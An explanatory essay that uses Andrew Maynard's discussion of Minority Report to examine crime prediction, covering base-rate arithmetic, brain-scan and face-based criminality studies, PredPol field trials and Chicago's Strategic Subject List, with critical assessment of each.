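# Andrew Maynard on Predicting Crime: Minority Report, Algorithms and Justice

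## Maynard's argument from the film

Andrew Maynard is a scientist at Arizona State University who studies how societies handle new technology. He trained as a physicist, with a Cambridge doctorate on ultrafine airborne particles, and has worked on nanotechnology safety and public health, according to the university's profile, *Andrew Maynard*. In his book *Films from the Future* (November 2018), he uses twelve science fiction films to consider what real technologies might make possible, whom they might hurt and how people could develop them responsibly. He uses *Jurassic Park* to discuss reviving extinct species, for example, and *Never Let Me Go* to discuss human cloning. In chapter four he pairs Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002) with real attempts to predict bad behaviour.

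### The film

Spielberg adapted *Minority Report* from a 1956 short story by Philip K. Dick and set it in Washington in 2054. A police unit called Precrime arrests people for murders they have not yet committed. It acts on the visions of three people, the precogs, who see killings in advance. When one precog's vision differs from those of the other two, Precrime removes this "minority report" from the record, and the public still believes that the precogs are never wrong.

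John Anderton, who runs the unit, then learns that the precogs have named him as the future killer of Leo Crow. He flees because he knows nobody at Precrime will listen to an argument. By the time he finds Crow, he believes that Crow kidnapped and murdered his son. He intends to kill Crow but then decides not to. The two men struggle, the gun goes off and Crow dies.

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in a 2026 essay for TeachPrivacy, his training company, that the precogs saw the event correctly but saw only part of what makes a murder. Murder requires a state of mind as well as an act, and the vision did not show what Anderton was thinking.

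The last confrontation depends on a similar gap. The precogs have forecast that Lamar Burgess, the director of Precrime, will kill Anderton. In the dialogue reproduced in Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes*, Anderton tells Burgess that he can shoot and go to prison, which would prove that the system works, or hold back, which would prove the precogs wrong and end Precrime. Anderton argues that people who know their future can change it. Burgess then shoots himself instead of Anderton.

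### The chapter

In the excerpt he posted in September 2018, Maynard begins by saying there is "something quite enticing about the idea of predicting how people will behave". He suggests the same appeal lies behind personality profiling and theories about the roles people prefer in a team. He then turns to predicting when people will behave badly "and taking steps to prevent this".

A manager who gives job applicants a personality test is, like Precrime, guessing at future conduct from present signs. Few people worry about such tests, mostly because the worst a bad guess can do is lose the applicant a job. Precrime differs in what the police do with the guess and in how little the person they target can do about it.

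Maynard signals early that he doubts the science. He titled one section of the chapter *The "Science" of Predicting Bad Behavior*, and the description of the podcast episode in which he reads from the chapter also puts "predicting" in quotation marks. An excerpt from an early draft opens with a *Guardian* headline from March 2017, "Brain scans can spot criminals, scientists say". The quotation marks express Maynard's suspicion, but only the studies behind such headlines can show whether it is justified.

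The next headings are "Criminal Brain Scans", "Machine Learning-Based Precognition" and "Big Brother, Meet Big Data". In that order, each method of forecasting involves the person less directly. A brain scan measures something inside the individual. Machine learning software finds patterns in past records instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and it mostly compares the individual with other people whose records look similar. With enough data, a police force or a company can make that comparison without the person knowing.

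Maynard gives his general recommendations in the book's opening chapter, where they apply to every technology he covers. Most scientists, he writes, care deeply about who gets hurt, but new technologies interact with society in such complicated ways that their makers struggle to work out what could go wrong. He therefore wants a much wider group of people to help decide how to use these technologies, especially people whom scientists and engineers tend to overlook. He also worries about harm to "communities that all too easily slip between the cracks". Applying this to crime prediction would give a say to the people whom a forecast is most likely to flag, who seldom build or buy the software.

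Katina Michael, who reviewed the book for *Technology and Society* (2020), found it intriguing that Maynard looks for "significant positive learnings" in a film that most people would treat as a backdrop for dystopia. Her review is warm, and she teaches at the same university as Maynard, but her description fits the opening chapter, in which Maynard calls himself a technology geek and wants to steer innovation rather than stop it.

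The principle of wider participation concerns who decides, and leaves open what they should decide. Arguments about *Minority Report* often confuse two questions that matter to that decision. The factual question is how many of the people flagged by a forecast would really have done what it predicted. The moral and legal question is what anyone may do to a person because of a forecast, supposing it is accurate. A system can fail on the first question before anyone reaches the second, and many real systems risk this for a reason that has little to do with the quality of their software.

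### Why rare crimes are hard to forecast

The base rate is the share of a group that does what a forecaster is trying to predict. A false positive is someone the forecast flags who would not have done it. When the base rate is low, false positives can far outnumber the people flagged correctly, even if the test looks very good.

In an invented example, 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a violent crime in the coming year. A test correctly flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 people, or 4,995. The police then have a list of 5,085 people, under 2% of whom will commit a violent crime that year.

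The seller of this test could truthfully call it 95% accurate, since it gives the right answer for 94,995 of the 100,000 residents. But a test that flagged nobody would give the right answer for 99,900 of them, making it 99.9% accurate and useless. A police chief can therefore learn almost nothing about the people on the list from a single accuracy figure.

The figure that matters to the people on the list is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of future offenders whom the test picks out, and *f* the false positive rate (the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags), then

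positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

In the example *s* is 0.9, *f* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.001. Keeping the test exactly the same and changing only the group gives very different results:

| Base rate | Future offenders flagged | Other people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |

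So the same test could be useless for screening a whole city but fairly informative in a small group where violence is common. In the first row, catching more offenders would hardly help, because a test that caught all 100 would still be wrong about 98% of the people it flagged. A much lower false positive rate would help, but it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for even half the names on the list to be correct.

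Real accuracy claims often omit the information needed for this calculation. The US Department of Homeland Security reported that FAST, a research project meant to identify potential terrorists from their vital signs and body language, was 70% accurate in tests. Popular Science's *Should We Use Big Data To Punish Crimes Before They're Committed?* (2013) noted that the meaning of this figure was unclear and raised the possibility that the experimenters had simply told some subjects to act like terrorists. Even if the system caught 70% of real attackers and cleared 70% of everyone else, among a million travellers including ten attackers it would flag seven attackers and about 300,000 other people.

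Predictions about people who already have criminal records are similarly lopsided. The Conversation's *Can we predict who will turn to crime* describes experiments by a researcher named Berk, whose algorithms used as many as 36 predictors, including prior arrests, age at first arrest and closeness to high-crime neighbourhoods. Berk correctly identified 99% of the past offenders who were unlikely to commit a homicide, and 97% of the prison inmates who were unlikely to commit serious misconduct. The results were far worse for high-risk people, with accuracy of only 9% on one of the outcomes. The high figures are easier to achieve because, where homicide is rare, labelling everyone "low risk" would be correct almost every time.

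### Why an arrest hides the error

Precrime could never have found any of this out from its own results. If the police in the invented city locked up all 5,085 people on the list for the year, the number of violent offenders would fall from 100 to the 10 whom the test missed. That fall would be real, but the crime figures would be the same if the police had locked up only the 90 people on the list who would have offended. The other 4,995 would have committed no violent crimes if left free, and nothing in the record would distinguish them from the 90.

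Solove and his co-author Hideyuki Matsumi call this the preemptive intervention problem. Once somebody acts on a forecast, the feedback that would have shown whether it was accurate disappears. They also describe how prediction makes it harder for the accused to defend themselves. Someone on trial for a past crime can produce an alibi or challenge a witness, but a claim about next year can't yet be disproved, so the accused loses the main means the law gives people for contesting an accusation.

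This makes the deleted minority reports more important than they first appear. If every arrest destroys the evidence of whether the forecast was true, disagreement among the precogs is almost the only sign of error Precrime has left, and the unit deletes it. The forecast about Anderton is tested only because he escapes.

Forecasters can get around this problem by testing a method on old records, where the outcomes are known, provided that nobody acted on similar forecasts at the time. They can also choose not to act on a random share of their forecasts and see what happens. An agency might do this with forecasts of missed appointments, but it could hardly do so with forecasts of killings. The forecasts that would justify the most drastic action are therefore also among the hardest to check.

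Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. Solove and Matsumi include self-fulfilling prophecy among their objections. For example, an employer might turn a man away because a computer rates him a likely thief, leaving him with one fewer honest way to earn a living. If he then steals, the rating appears to have been correct.

Dick's original story handles this more cleverly than the film. Its three precogs produce different reports, each accounting for the effect of the one before. In the first, Anderton commits the murder. In the second, he has read the first report and changes his mind. The third predicts his final decision to kill, which he carries out. The forecast thus helps cause the event it predicts. Spielberg's version has no true minority report about Anderton, which Robert Batey, a legal scholar whom Solove quotes, called "the ultimate betrayal of Dick's story". Gary Goldman,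 who wrote the first script, complained that Spielberg took free will as given and treated Precrime as bad because it violated the Constitution, whereas Dick "was willing to question everything".

### If the forecast were right

Even if all of these problems were solved and the forecasts were as good as the public in the film believes, Solove would still object. He and Matsumi grant that the predictions in *Minority Report* are far more accurate than a criminal trial might be, but they hold that punishing people for crimes they have not committed still "crosses an ethical line". On this view, even a positive predictive value of 100% would not make the punishment fair, because the person has not yet done anything to deserve it.

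Their second argument is about power. Algorithmic predictions, they write, are "used not to see the future but to shape it". A lender, employer or court that acts on a forecast decides part of someone's future, regardless of what that person might have chosen to do. The forecast is also based on the past, mostly that of other people. The precogs had a vision of Anderton himself, whereas a statistical system would use records of people who resemble him, on the assumption that he will do as they did. Solove cites the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who argues that a criminal sentence based on such a forecast in effect punishes someone for belonging to a statistical group.

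The first argument is very strong against punishment and weaker against other kinds of action. Police officers who see a man raise a knife can stop him before he strikes, and the law of attempt allows courts to punish people whose crimes never succeeded, though it requires intent and some step towards the crime. Stopping a killing and punishing the would-be killer are separate acts. Precrime's officers do both. They prevent the murder and then lock the person up as if it had taken place, when they could have just taken away the weapon. Much of the disagreement is about measures between these extremes, such as closer supervision, refusing bail or offering help, and there accuracy matters again. A list that is wrong about 98 people in every 100 might be good enough for deciding who gets the address of a counselling service, but it is nowhere near good enough for deciding who goes to prison.

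Megan Stevenson, an economist at George Mason University's law school, said in the university's *'Pre-crime' judgment a thing of the future?* (2017) that "we already live in a 'Minority Report' state". Officials have long based criminal justice decisions on predictions about future crime, Stevenson argued, and the newer assessment tools make the practice formal. Stevenson sees this as a chance to shape how the practice works, and says a tool's effects "depend crucially on the details of implementation".

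A practice can be both old and unjust, so this does not refute Solove. But critics have to compare the software with the judge's own predictions, because a court that drops the software still has to guess whether a defendant will return for trial or hurt someone. A judge's guess is also harder to inspect than a formula. Anyone who fully accepts Solove's principle would have to object to that guess too, at least where it lengthens a sentence. Those who accept it only in part need to know whether the tool does better or worse than the judge, for whom, and how much it harms the people it gets wrong.

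### The film as a guide

Some scholars doubt that *Minority Report* is a good place to learn about these issues. *Precog visions* (Mehitabel Glenhaber and Hamsini Sridharan, *Social Studies of Science*, 2025) examines how technology journalists use the film. Reporters often ask whether it "predicted the future", even though its story is about the dangers of prediction. The paper follows three technologies through this coverage: gesture-controlled screens, targeted advertising, and predictive policing, which uses data and statistical models to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

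The film gets some of its authority from the scientists, engineers and futurists Spielberg brought together, before the script was final, to design a plausible Washington for 2054. But urban planners could not talk him out of a city of towers, and Joel Garreau, who attended the meetings, recalled that no vision of the future was acceptable "if it got in the way of the chase scenes". A film can also advertise new technology. John Underkoffler, who designed the gesture-controlled screens, treated their appearance in the film as a working prototype and went on to found a company that developed the idea.

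Glenhaber and Sridharan's more serious charge concerns race. They found that the press coverage they studied gave a Silicon Valley picture of surveillance that left out both race and the human body. Their criticism is of the press, but the worry also applies to books like Maynard's. Someone who thinks about crime prediction through the precogs will picture a system that directly sees each person's future. Actual forecasting software learns from records, and arrest records depend on where the police looked as well as on who broke the law.

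Maynard anticipates the general complaint in the opening chapter of *Films from the Future*. He concedes that filmmakers take liberties with science, but says that worrying about their accuracy misses the point, because "these are stories about our relationship with the future". He chose each film as a starting point for discussion, and left out some better ones, including *Blade Runner*, because they did not fit the story he wanted to tell about technology. He also values films because people don't need qualifications to talk about them. Someone who failed high school can argue about *Minority Report* with a Nobel Prize winner. This matters to him because he believes the people experts overlook should be part of the conversation.

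This seems a good enough defence against complaints about towers and gadgets. It even turns the film's least realistic feature into an advantage. Because the precogs are nearly infallible, viewers cannot dismiss Precrime as faulty and have to ask whether a correct forecast would justify an arrest. The charge about race is harder to answer this way. Maynard asks his readers to watch "with a good dose of critical thinking", but the precogs do not learn from police records, so a viewer could watch the film very carefully and never wonder where an algorithm's data came from.

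## Reading criminal intent from brain scans and faces

Maynard quotes a *Guardian* headline about brain scans spotting criminals. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) describe the experiment behind it in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*. They scanned 40 volunteers from one part of Virginia, who committed no crime but made choices in a game about smuggling.

The researchers wanted to know whether brain activity reflects a distinction that American law draws between two guilty states of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US jurisdictions follow, a courier who is sure that her suitcase contains drugs acts knowingly. A courier who is aware of a substantial risk but isn't sure acts recklessly, which the law treats as less serious. In a killing, the difference can determine whether the defendant is eligible for the death penalty. In an earlier study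 that Vilares and colleagues cite, ordinary people reading crime scenarios confused the two about 45% of the time. A brain measure that did better would supply the information about state of mind that Solove found missing from the precogs' vision of Anderton.

### A state of mind in the scanner

The volunteers lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In each round they saw between one and five suitcases, only one of which held contraband, and decided whether to carry a randomly chosen suitcase through a checkpoint. They knew they would be carrying contraband if there was only one suitcase, but the chance fell to one in five if there were five. The researchers also varied the chance of a search, from zero to 80%. In the instructions, they called the contraband "valuable content" to avoid putting off people who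 dislike breaking the law.

An fMRI scan gives an activity level for each of many thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. With so many measurements and so few people, a program can almost always find some combination of voxels that fits the scans it has learned from, purely by luck, and then fails on new ones. Vilares and colleagues used a method called elastic-net regression to limit this. The program gives each voxel *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and looks for the weights that minimise

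prediction error + λ₁ Σ|*w*ᵢ| + λ₂ Σ*w*ᵢ².

The first penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the model uses fewer voxels. The squared penalty discourages very large weights and lets the model spread weight across neighbouring voxels with similar activity. The researchers then tested the model on scans they had held back from training.

Half the volunteers learned the chance of a search before they saw the suitcases, and the other half learned it afterwards. The order greatly affected the results. The table shows the share of scans that the model correctly classified as coming from rounds with one suitcase (knowing) or several (reckless). Guessing would be right about half the time.

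| Suitcases in the reckless rounds | Search risk shown first | Suitcases shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.3% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 71% | 32.1% |

The model worked fairly well on 20 people but did worse than chance on the other 20. Even in the group where it worked, it could not reliably distinguish certainty from a 50% risk. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may wait until they have all the information before working out the risk they are taking. The order in which volunteers received the information also affected their behaviour. When the chance of a search was 60%, those who learned this first agreed to carry the suitcase 40% of the time, compared with 59% for those who learned it later.

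The number of suitcases on the screen cannot by itself explain why the model succeeded with only one of the groups, since both saw the same pictures. The number is a concern because some of the areas that indicated recklessness are in the part of the brain that processes vision.

The headline's more basic error is that the model did not predict anyone's choice. It classified a volunteer's mental state in a single round, and the same volunteer could be knowing in one round and reckless in the next. It also used only the rounds in which the volunteer had agreed to carry the suitcase. Even a perfect version could not predict who will smuggle next year, because it could only identify what smugglers knew if they were scanned while smuggling.

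Vilares and colleagues made most of these points themselves. They wrote that it "would be absurd" to suggest that classifying brain data could replace assessing a defendant's mental state, and that they did not know whether a scan could ever reveal what someone was thinking minutes or years earlier. They also pointed out that the model depended on common sense. It could learn what knowledge looks like in the brain only because the researchers had already decided, without any scan, that a person offered one suitcase knows what is in it. They made a narrower claim, more interesting to lawyers, that if knowing and reckless people differ psychologically, the law has some basis for punishing them differently.

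In a National Academies publication, the neuroscientist Joshua Buckholtz distinguishes between revealing mental states and predicting future behaviour, both of which a court might want from brain science. Success at one is no evidence of success at the other, and predicting behaviour needs a different kind of experiment, in which researchers scan people and then wait to see what they do.

### Scanning prisoners and waiting

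Eyal Aharoni, Kent Kiehl and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in 2013. They scanned the brains of 96 male prisoners and tracked their rearrests over four years. Allen's doctoral dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (2021), which Aharoni supervised, describes the study and the work that followed it.

In the scanner, the men did a fast task that required them to respond to one kind of signal and hold back at another. When people respond by mistake, as they often do, activity normally rises in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps the brain notice errors and adjust. Aharoni's team reasoned that men with a smaller rise after their errors might also be worse at controlling their impulses outside prison.

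The men with lower activity had a 60% probability of rearrest, compared with 46% for the men with higher activity, and the average time to rearrest was about 25 months rather than 32. ZME Science (2013) reported that the low-activity men had a 2.6-fold higher rate of rearrest. That figure is also accurate, but it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other risk factors and takes account of how soon each arrest came. The plain percentages are more useful to a parole board. If a board had kept every low-activity man in prison and released the others, it would have been wrong about four in ten of the men it kept, and nearly half of those it released would have been rearrested.

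In a later analysis, Aharoni and colleagues measured how often their model could tell which of two men would be arrested again, when only one of them would be. It chose correctly more than 75% of the time with the brain data and 68% of the time without. The improvement is real, but these percentages are a poor guide to how many flagged people would reoffend. Every pair contains exactly one future offender, so the base rate in the test is always half, however rare the crime is. In 2013, Kiehl told reporters, "This isn't ready for prime time."

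Follow-up studies reported higher accuracy, though often with the same men. *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added recordings of the brain's electrical activity for 45 of the original 96, and Allen reports that its best model was 83% accurate. Allen's dissertation used scans of 442 other inmates to choose which brain regions to examine, but tested the resulting forecasts on 95 men from the 2013 sample. Another chapter used 91 of them. A model tends to be more accurate for the people whose data were used to build it than for others, and Allen acknowledges that none of the earlier studies had tested the method on an entirely new sample.

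Allen then ran the replication with 290 men and 248 women. The results gave what the dissertation calls "modest support": activity in the same region helped to predict felony rearrests among the women and violent felony rearrests among the men. In 2013 the strongest result had been for nonviolent crimes, for which ZME Science reported a 4.3-fold difference. A measure of a stable tendency to offend should predict roughly the same kinds of crime each time. Testing several kinds of rearrest in two groups also gives several chances to find a link by luck. The replication is still better evidence than anything before it, because the sample was large and new, but it came from the same circle of researchers and supports a weaker claim than the original numbers suggested.

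Kiehl has also tested "brain age" as a predictor of rearrest. The Marshall Project reported in *A Dangerous Brain* (2018) that his team had trained software to estimate a person's age from a brain scan, then applied it to people whose rearrest records they already had. The estimates seemed to predict rearrest better than the behavioural and personality factors in existing risk assessments. But young people are more likely to be arrested than older people, and courts can find out a defendant's age without a scan, so brain age should be compared with actual age.

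In 2020, *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* forecast that AI predictions of reoffending from brain data were "likely to become available in the near future". Six years later this has hardly happened. Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, found that criminal courts and forensic clinics still use brain scans mostly to diagnose neurological conditions such as brain damage. They put the accuracy of ordinary risk assessments at 65–75%. In one study they cite, a model based mainly on earlier convictions, long-term cannabis use and reactive aggression scored 68–75%, and adding biological measures raised this to 72–80%.

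An improvement of about five percentage points might be worth having if scans were cheap and the results could be replicated in new groups. Haveman and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, as were the clinicians, ethicists, academics and people with personal experience whom they interviewed. They also warn that these accuracy figures describe groups rather than individuals, a weakness that ordinary risk assessments share. People may be more likely to overlook this weakness with a brain scan, because an image of one man's brain seems to be evidence about him specifically.

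Consent is also a problem. A prisoner who hopes for early release cannot easily refuse a scan, and Haveman and colleagues doubt that agreement under such pressure is voluntary.

### Criminals by photograph

A face can be photographed without a scanner or the person's consent. In their 2016 paper *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang reported that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces alone. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They counted the men in 730 of the photographs as criminals and those in the other 1,126 as non-criminals. Their best program, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly, compared with the 61% that would have been correct if every man had been labelled a non-criminal.

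Wu and Zhang also found that, on average, the criminals' upper lips were 23% more curved and the inner corners of their eyes were about 6% closer together than in the other group. They then asked which features of a face "betray its owner's propensity for crimes".

The problem is that the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. The police supplied or published all the pictures of criminals, 330 of which showed wanted suspects. Wu and Zhang collected the non-criminals' pictures from the internet, and about half of those men had university degrees. Any difference between police file photographs and website pictures would therefore also separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" in this data, and a neural network can use any such difference to classify them.

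To try to rule out mistakes, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random, retrained the programs and found that accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that the two sets of photographs must really differ. They were right, but the test could not show whether the difference lay in the men's faces or in the source of the photographs. Shuffling the labels puts police photographs and website photographs into both groups, so it removes both kinds of difference. The test can detect a program that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to recognise where a picture came from.

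The best-known criticism came from Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, in *Physiognomy's New Clothes*. They placed the work in the long history of physiognomy, the pseudoscientific belief that facial features reveal character, and argued that the models were deeply flawed. Todorov's involvement was awkward for Wu and Zhang, who had drawn on his research in psychology. He studies first impressions and can predict which faces people will call trustworthy or dominant, but he does not think those impressions are accurate.

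In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang rejected the charge of racism and said they had only wanted to know whether a machine could acquire humanlike first impressions. That is hard to reconcile with the original paper's question about propensity for crime. They conceded that treating court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal was "a serious oversight". They explained that the criminals' pictures were government-issued portraits, whereas organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. Critics had suggested that the software was just detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles, but did find the non-criminals "somewhat more relaxed", a difference that posing for an employer's website could explain. They also admitted that they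 could not control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they did.

Wu and Zhang's most effective reply was to calculate the chance that a man flagged by the program would break the law. They took its performance at face value, with 89% of criminals flagged and 7% of other men wrongly flagged. With a crime rate of 0.36%, the chance was only 4.39%. The citywide test for violence fails because of the same base-rate problem. Wu and Zhang offered the figure to calm people who feared the technology, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of it.

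In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues showed how easily differences in the source of photographs can produce a high accuracy score. They mainly criticised a 2020 paper in which Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported 97% accuracy. Hashemi and Hall's "criminal" images were police mugshots from a US government collection, all printed photographs later digitised with the same model of camera. Their "non-criminal" images came from five other collections of pictures taken directly of live people and saved in a different file format.

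Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots from the same government collection and 1,721 faces from an ordinary research collection, and trained a much simpler program to tell them apart. It was right 95.86% of the time. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which few if any of the people were likely to have a conviction. The program labelled 63% of them criminal. It had learned to recognise a particular set of pictures, so its labels for pictures from anywhere else were meaningless. Hashemi and Hall agreed to retract their paper.

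Hashemi and Hall had named Cesare Lombroso as an inspiration. Lombroso founded the Positivist School of criminology in the nineteenth century and held that some people are born criminals, with inherited flaws visible in their bodies as well as their behaviour. He popularised measuring faces to find these flaws. Later scientists discredited his research because it lacked valid control groups of similar people who had committed no crime. The modern studies use better equipment but repeat this mistake. The photographs in their comparison group differ from the criminals' in so many other ways that the comparison is almost worthless.

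Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer experiment, using identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They do not expect it to work, and they think the problem itself makes no sense. Suppose a man who has never considered crime thinks of a plan, carries it out, goes to prison and is eventually released. A programmer with a photograph from each stage must decide which to label "criminal". Unless the man was born a criminal, his face would have to change when he had the idea, when he acted on it or when the court convicted him.

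This is a strong argument against reading crime directly from a face, but it does not rule out a statistical link, because people treat others differently depending on how they look. Writing for Chicago Booth, Todorov notes that borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates. If police officers and jurors respond to faces the same way, men who look untrustworthy will be convicted more often than their conduct warrants. A program trained on convictions could then do better than chance by learning those prejudices. Bowyer and colleagues mention one study that took all its photographs from the same source and found that human judges did slightly better than chance. Its author warned against using the results in criminal justice, except to understand how people see faces.

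Companies sell such products despite the weak science. A paper quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2024) lists Faception among the companies selling tools that grew out of this kind of research, although the European Union now bans some forms of crime prediction. Better AI would not fix the underlying problem. A more capable network trained on Wu and Zhang's photographs would probably score above 90%, because it would be even better at telling a police portrait from a picture on a law firm's website.

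## Police forecasts of where crime will happen and who will commit it

Maynard's chapter turns from brain scans to machine learning and big data. Police forces have plenty of data, mostly records of reported crimes and arrests. In the early 2010s, some began using it to forecast where crime was likely and who was likely to shoot someone or get shot.

### Forecasting places

PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021, became the best-known system for forecasting places. It treats crime a bit like earthquakes. After a burglary, the risk of another in the same spot rises for a while and then fades, like the risk of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in map square *n* at time *t* as

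λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

adding up one term for each past crime in the square, at time *t*ᵢ. The background rate μₙ is high in squares that had a lot of crime over the past year. Each crime then adds a temporary boost, where θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off and ω is how fast the boost fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, the boost would halve about once a week.

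The software needed only the type, date, time and address of each recorded crime, and nothing about individuals. Each morning it ranked squares 150 metres across, and commanders printed a map of the top 20 for each shift. They told officers to "get in the box" when they had time and use their own judgement once there.

Mohler and colleagues first tested the software against police crime analysts, who spent hours each day choosing the same number of boxes. The researchers counted how many burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes fell inside boxes that nobody had sent officers to patrol.

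| Area | Software | Analyst | Boxes placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software clearly chose better boxes than the analysts did, although more than 90% of crimes still happened somewhere else.

To test whether this reduced crime, the researchers ran a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police over a combined 510 days. Each day they randomly gave officers either the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. From this, Mohler and colleagues estimated that a typical amount of patrol prevented 4.3 crimes per division per week, a fall of 7.4%.

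That figure compares patrols in the software's boxes with an estimate for no patrols in the boxes. The estimated effect of the analysts' boxes was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error, so the trial can't show that the software's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' did.

Another problem is that the trial randomly assigned officers' maps but not how long they stayed in the boxes. Officers have less spare time on days with a lot of crime, so patrols could look effective even if they prevented nothing. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two of its founders, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) discusses this result alongside a separate field experiment in which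 forecasting high-risk blocks did not reduce property crime any more than ordinary hot-spot policing.

A patrol may prevent the crime that a forecast predicted, so the cleanest test is one in which officers ignore the forecasts. This happened in Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police paid $20,500 for their first year of forecasting software and then hardly used it. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the technology news site The Markup, compared 23,631 of Plainfield's forecasts from 2018 with the crimes that people or officers later reported. Each forecast named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet across and a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime.

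The journalists' test was fairly generous to the software. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet and left out those that officers had happened to visit. Even so, only 0.6% of robbery or aggravated assault forecasts and 0.1% of burglary forecasts came true. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered, about 10%.

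Low base rates explain much of this. The company issued 80 forecasts a day for a city that never reported more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day. The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems a little harsh. A rough calculation based on Plainfield's area of about six square miles suggests that the robbery and assault forecasts were several times better than boxes placed at random, and the burglary forecasts about twice as good.

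But a police chief's alternative to the software is the judgment of officers who already know roughly where crime happens, not random guessing. One study found that half of Seattle's reported crime occurred on 4.5% of its blocks. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also dropped the software, wrote that her officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

False positives can harm people as well as waste petrol. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there". The Markup cites a study which found that Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped became more distressed, and that this led to more delinquency later.

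In 2022 Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a University of Chicago model could forecast crime a week ahead, in squares about 1,000 feet across, with roughly 90% accuracy. Many news outlets repeated the number without saying what it measured. It is the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. As in the paired test of prisoners' brain scans, this means that, given one square where a crime happens and one where none does, the model gives the first a higher score about 90% of the time.

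Far fewer than 90% of the forecasts might come true, because crime is rare in any one square. If crime were going to occur in one square in 100, a model with that score might be right about fewer than 7% of the squares it flagged. The researchers also used their model to examine the police, and found signs that when crime rose, enforcement shifted from poorer neighbourhoods towards wealthier ones.

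### Chicago's list of people

In 2012, the Chicago police began forecasting which individuals would be involved in gun violence, using models built at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The first version of their Strategic Subject List used only arrest and homicide records. A man had a direct link to a homicide victim if police had arrested him together with someone who later became one, and an indirect link if they had arrested him with someone who had been arrested with a future victim. The model added up these links over five years, giving recent ones more weight, and estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide *victim*.

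In March 2013, after headquarters staff had reviewed the scores and made changes, police commanders received a list of 426 people and almost no instructions. Researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, sat in on 48 presentations at police management meetings and heard no mention of the list in more than two-thirds of them. In interviews, most commanders said they had told officers to visit the people on the list or to make contact if they noticed them.

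Saunders and colleagues, the RAND team, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, matching them by risk score, age and arrest history. Over the next year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. Chicago's homicide rate was already falling before the list appeared, and the list did not speed up the fall. The only clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That ratio is based on very small numbers, since only nine people on the list and five in the matched group were arrested for a shooting.

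The police explained that after a shooting, they looked through the list for suspects. Officers were using a forecast of who would be killed as a guide to who might have fired the gun. This may have solved some shootings, and Saunders and colleagues allow that it could have "improved justice" in that sense, but it had no detectable benefit for the people the list was supposed to protect.

The forecast had some predictive value, but it was not accurate in any everyday sense. About 0.7% of the people on the list died by homicide within a year, 233 times the rate for an average Chicago resident and about twice the rate for other people with links to a homicide victim. Yet more than 99% of them survived the year, and only three of the city's 405 homicide victims had been on the list. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence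 within 18 months. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.7%, because it covers a longer period and a far broader outcome than being killed.

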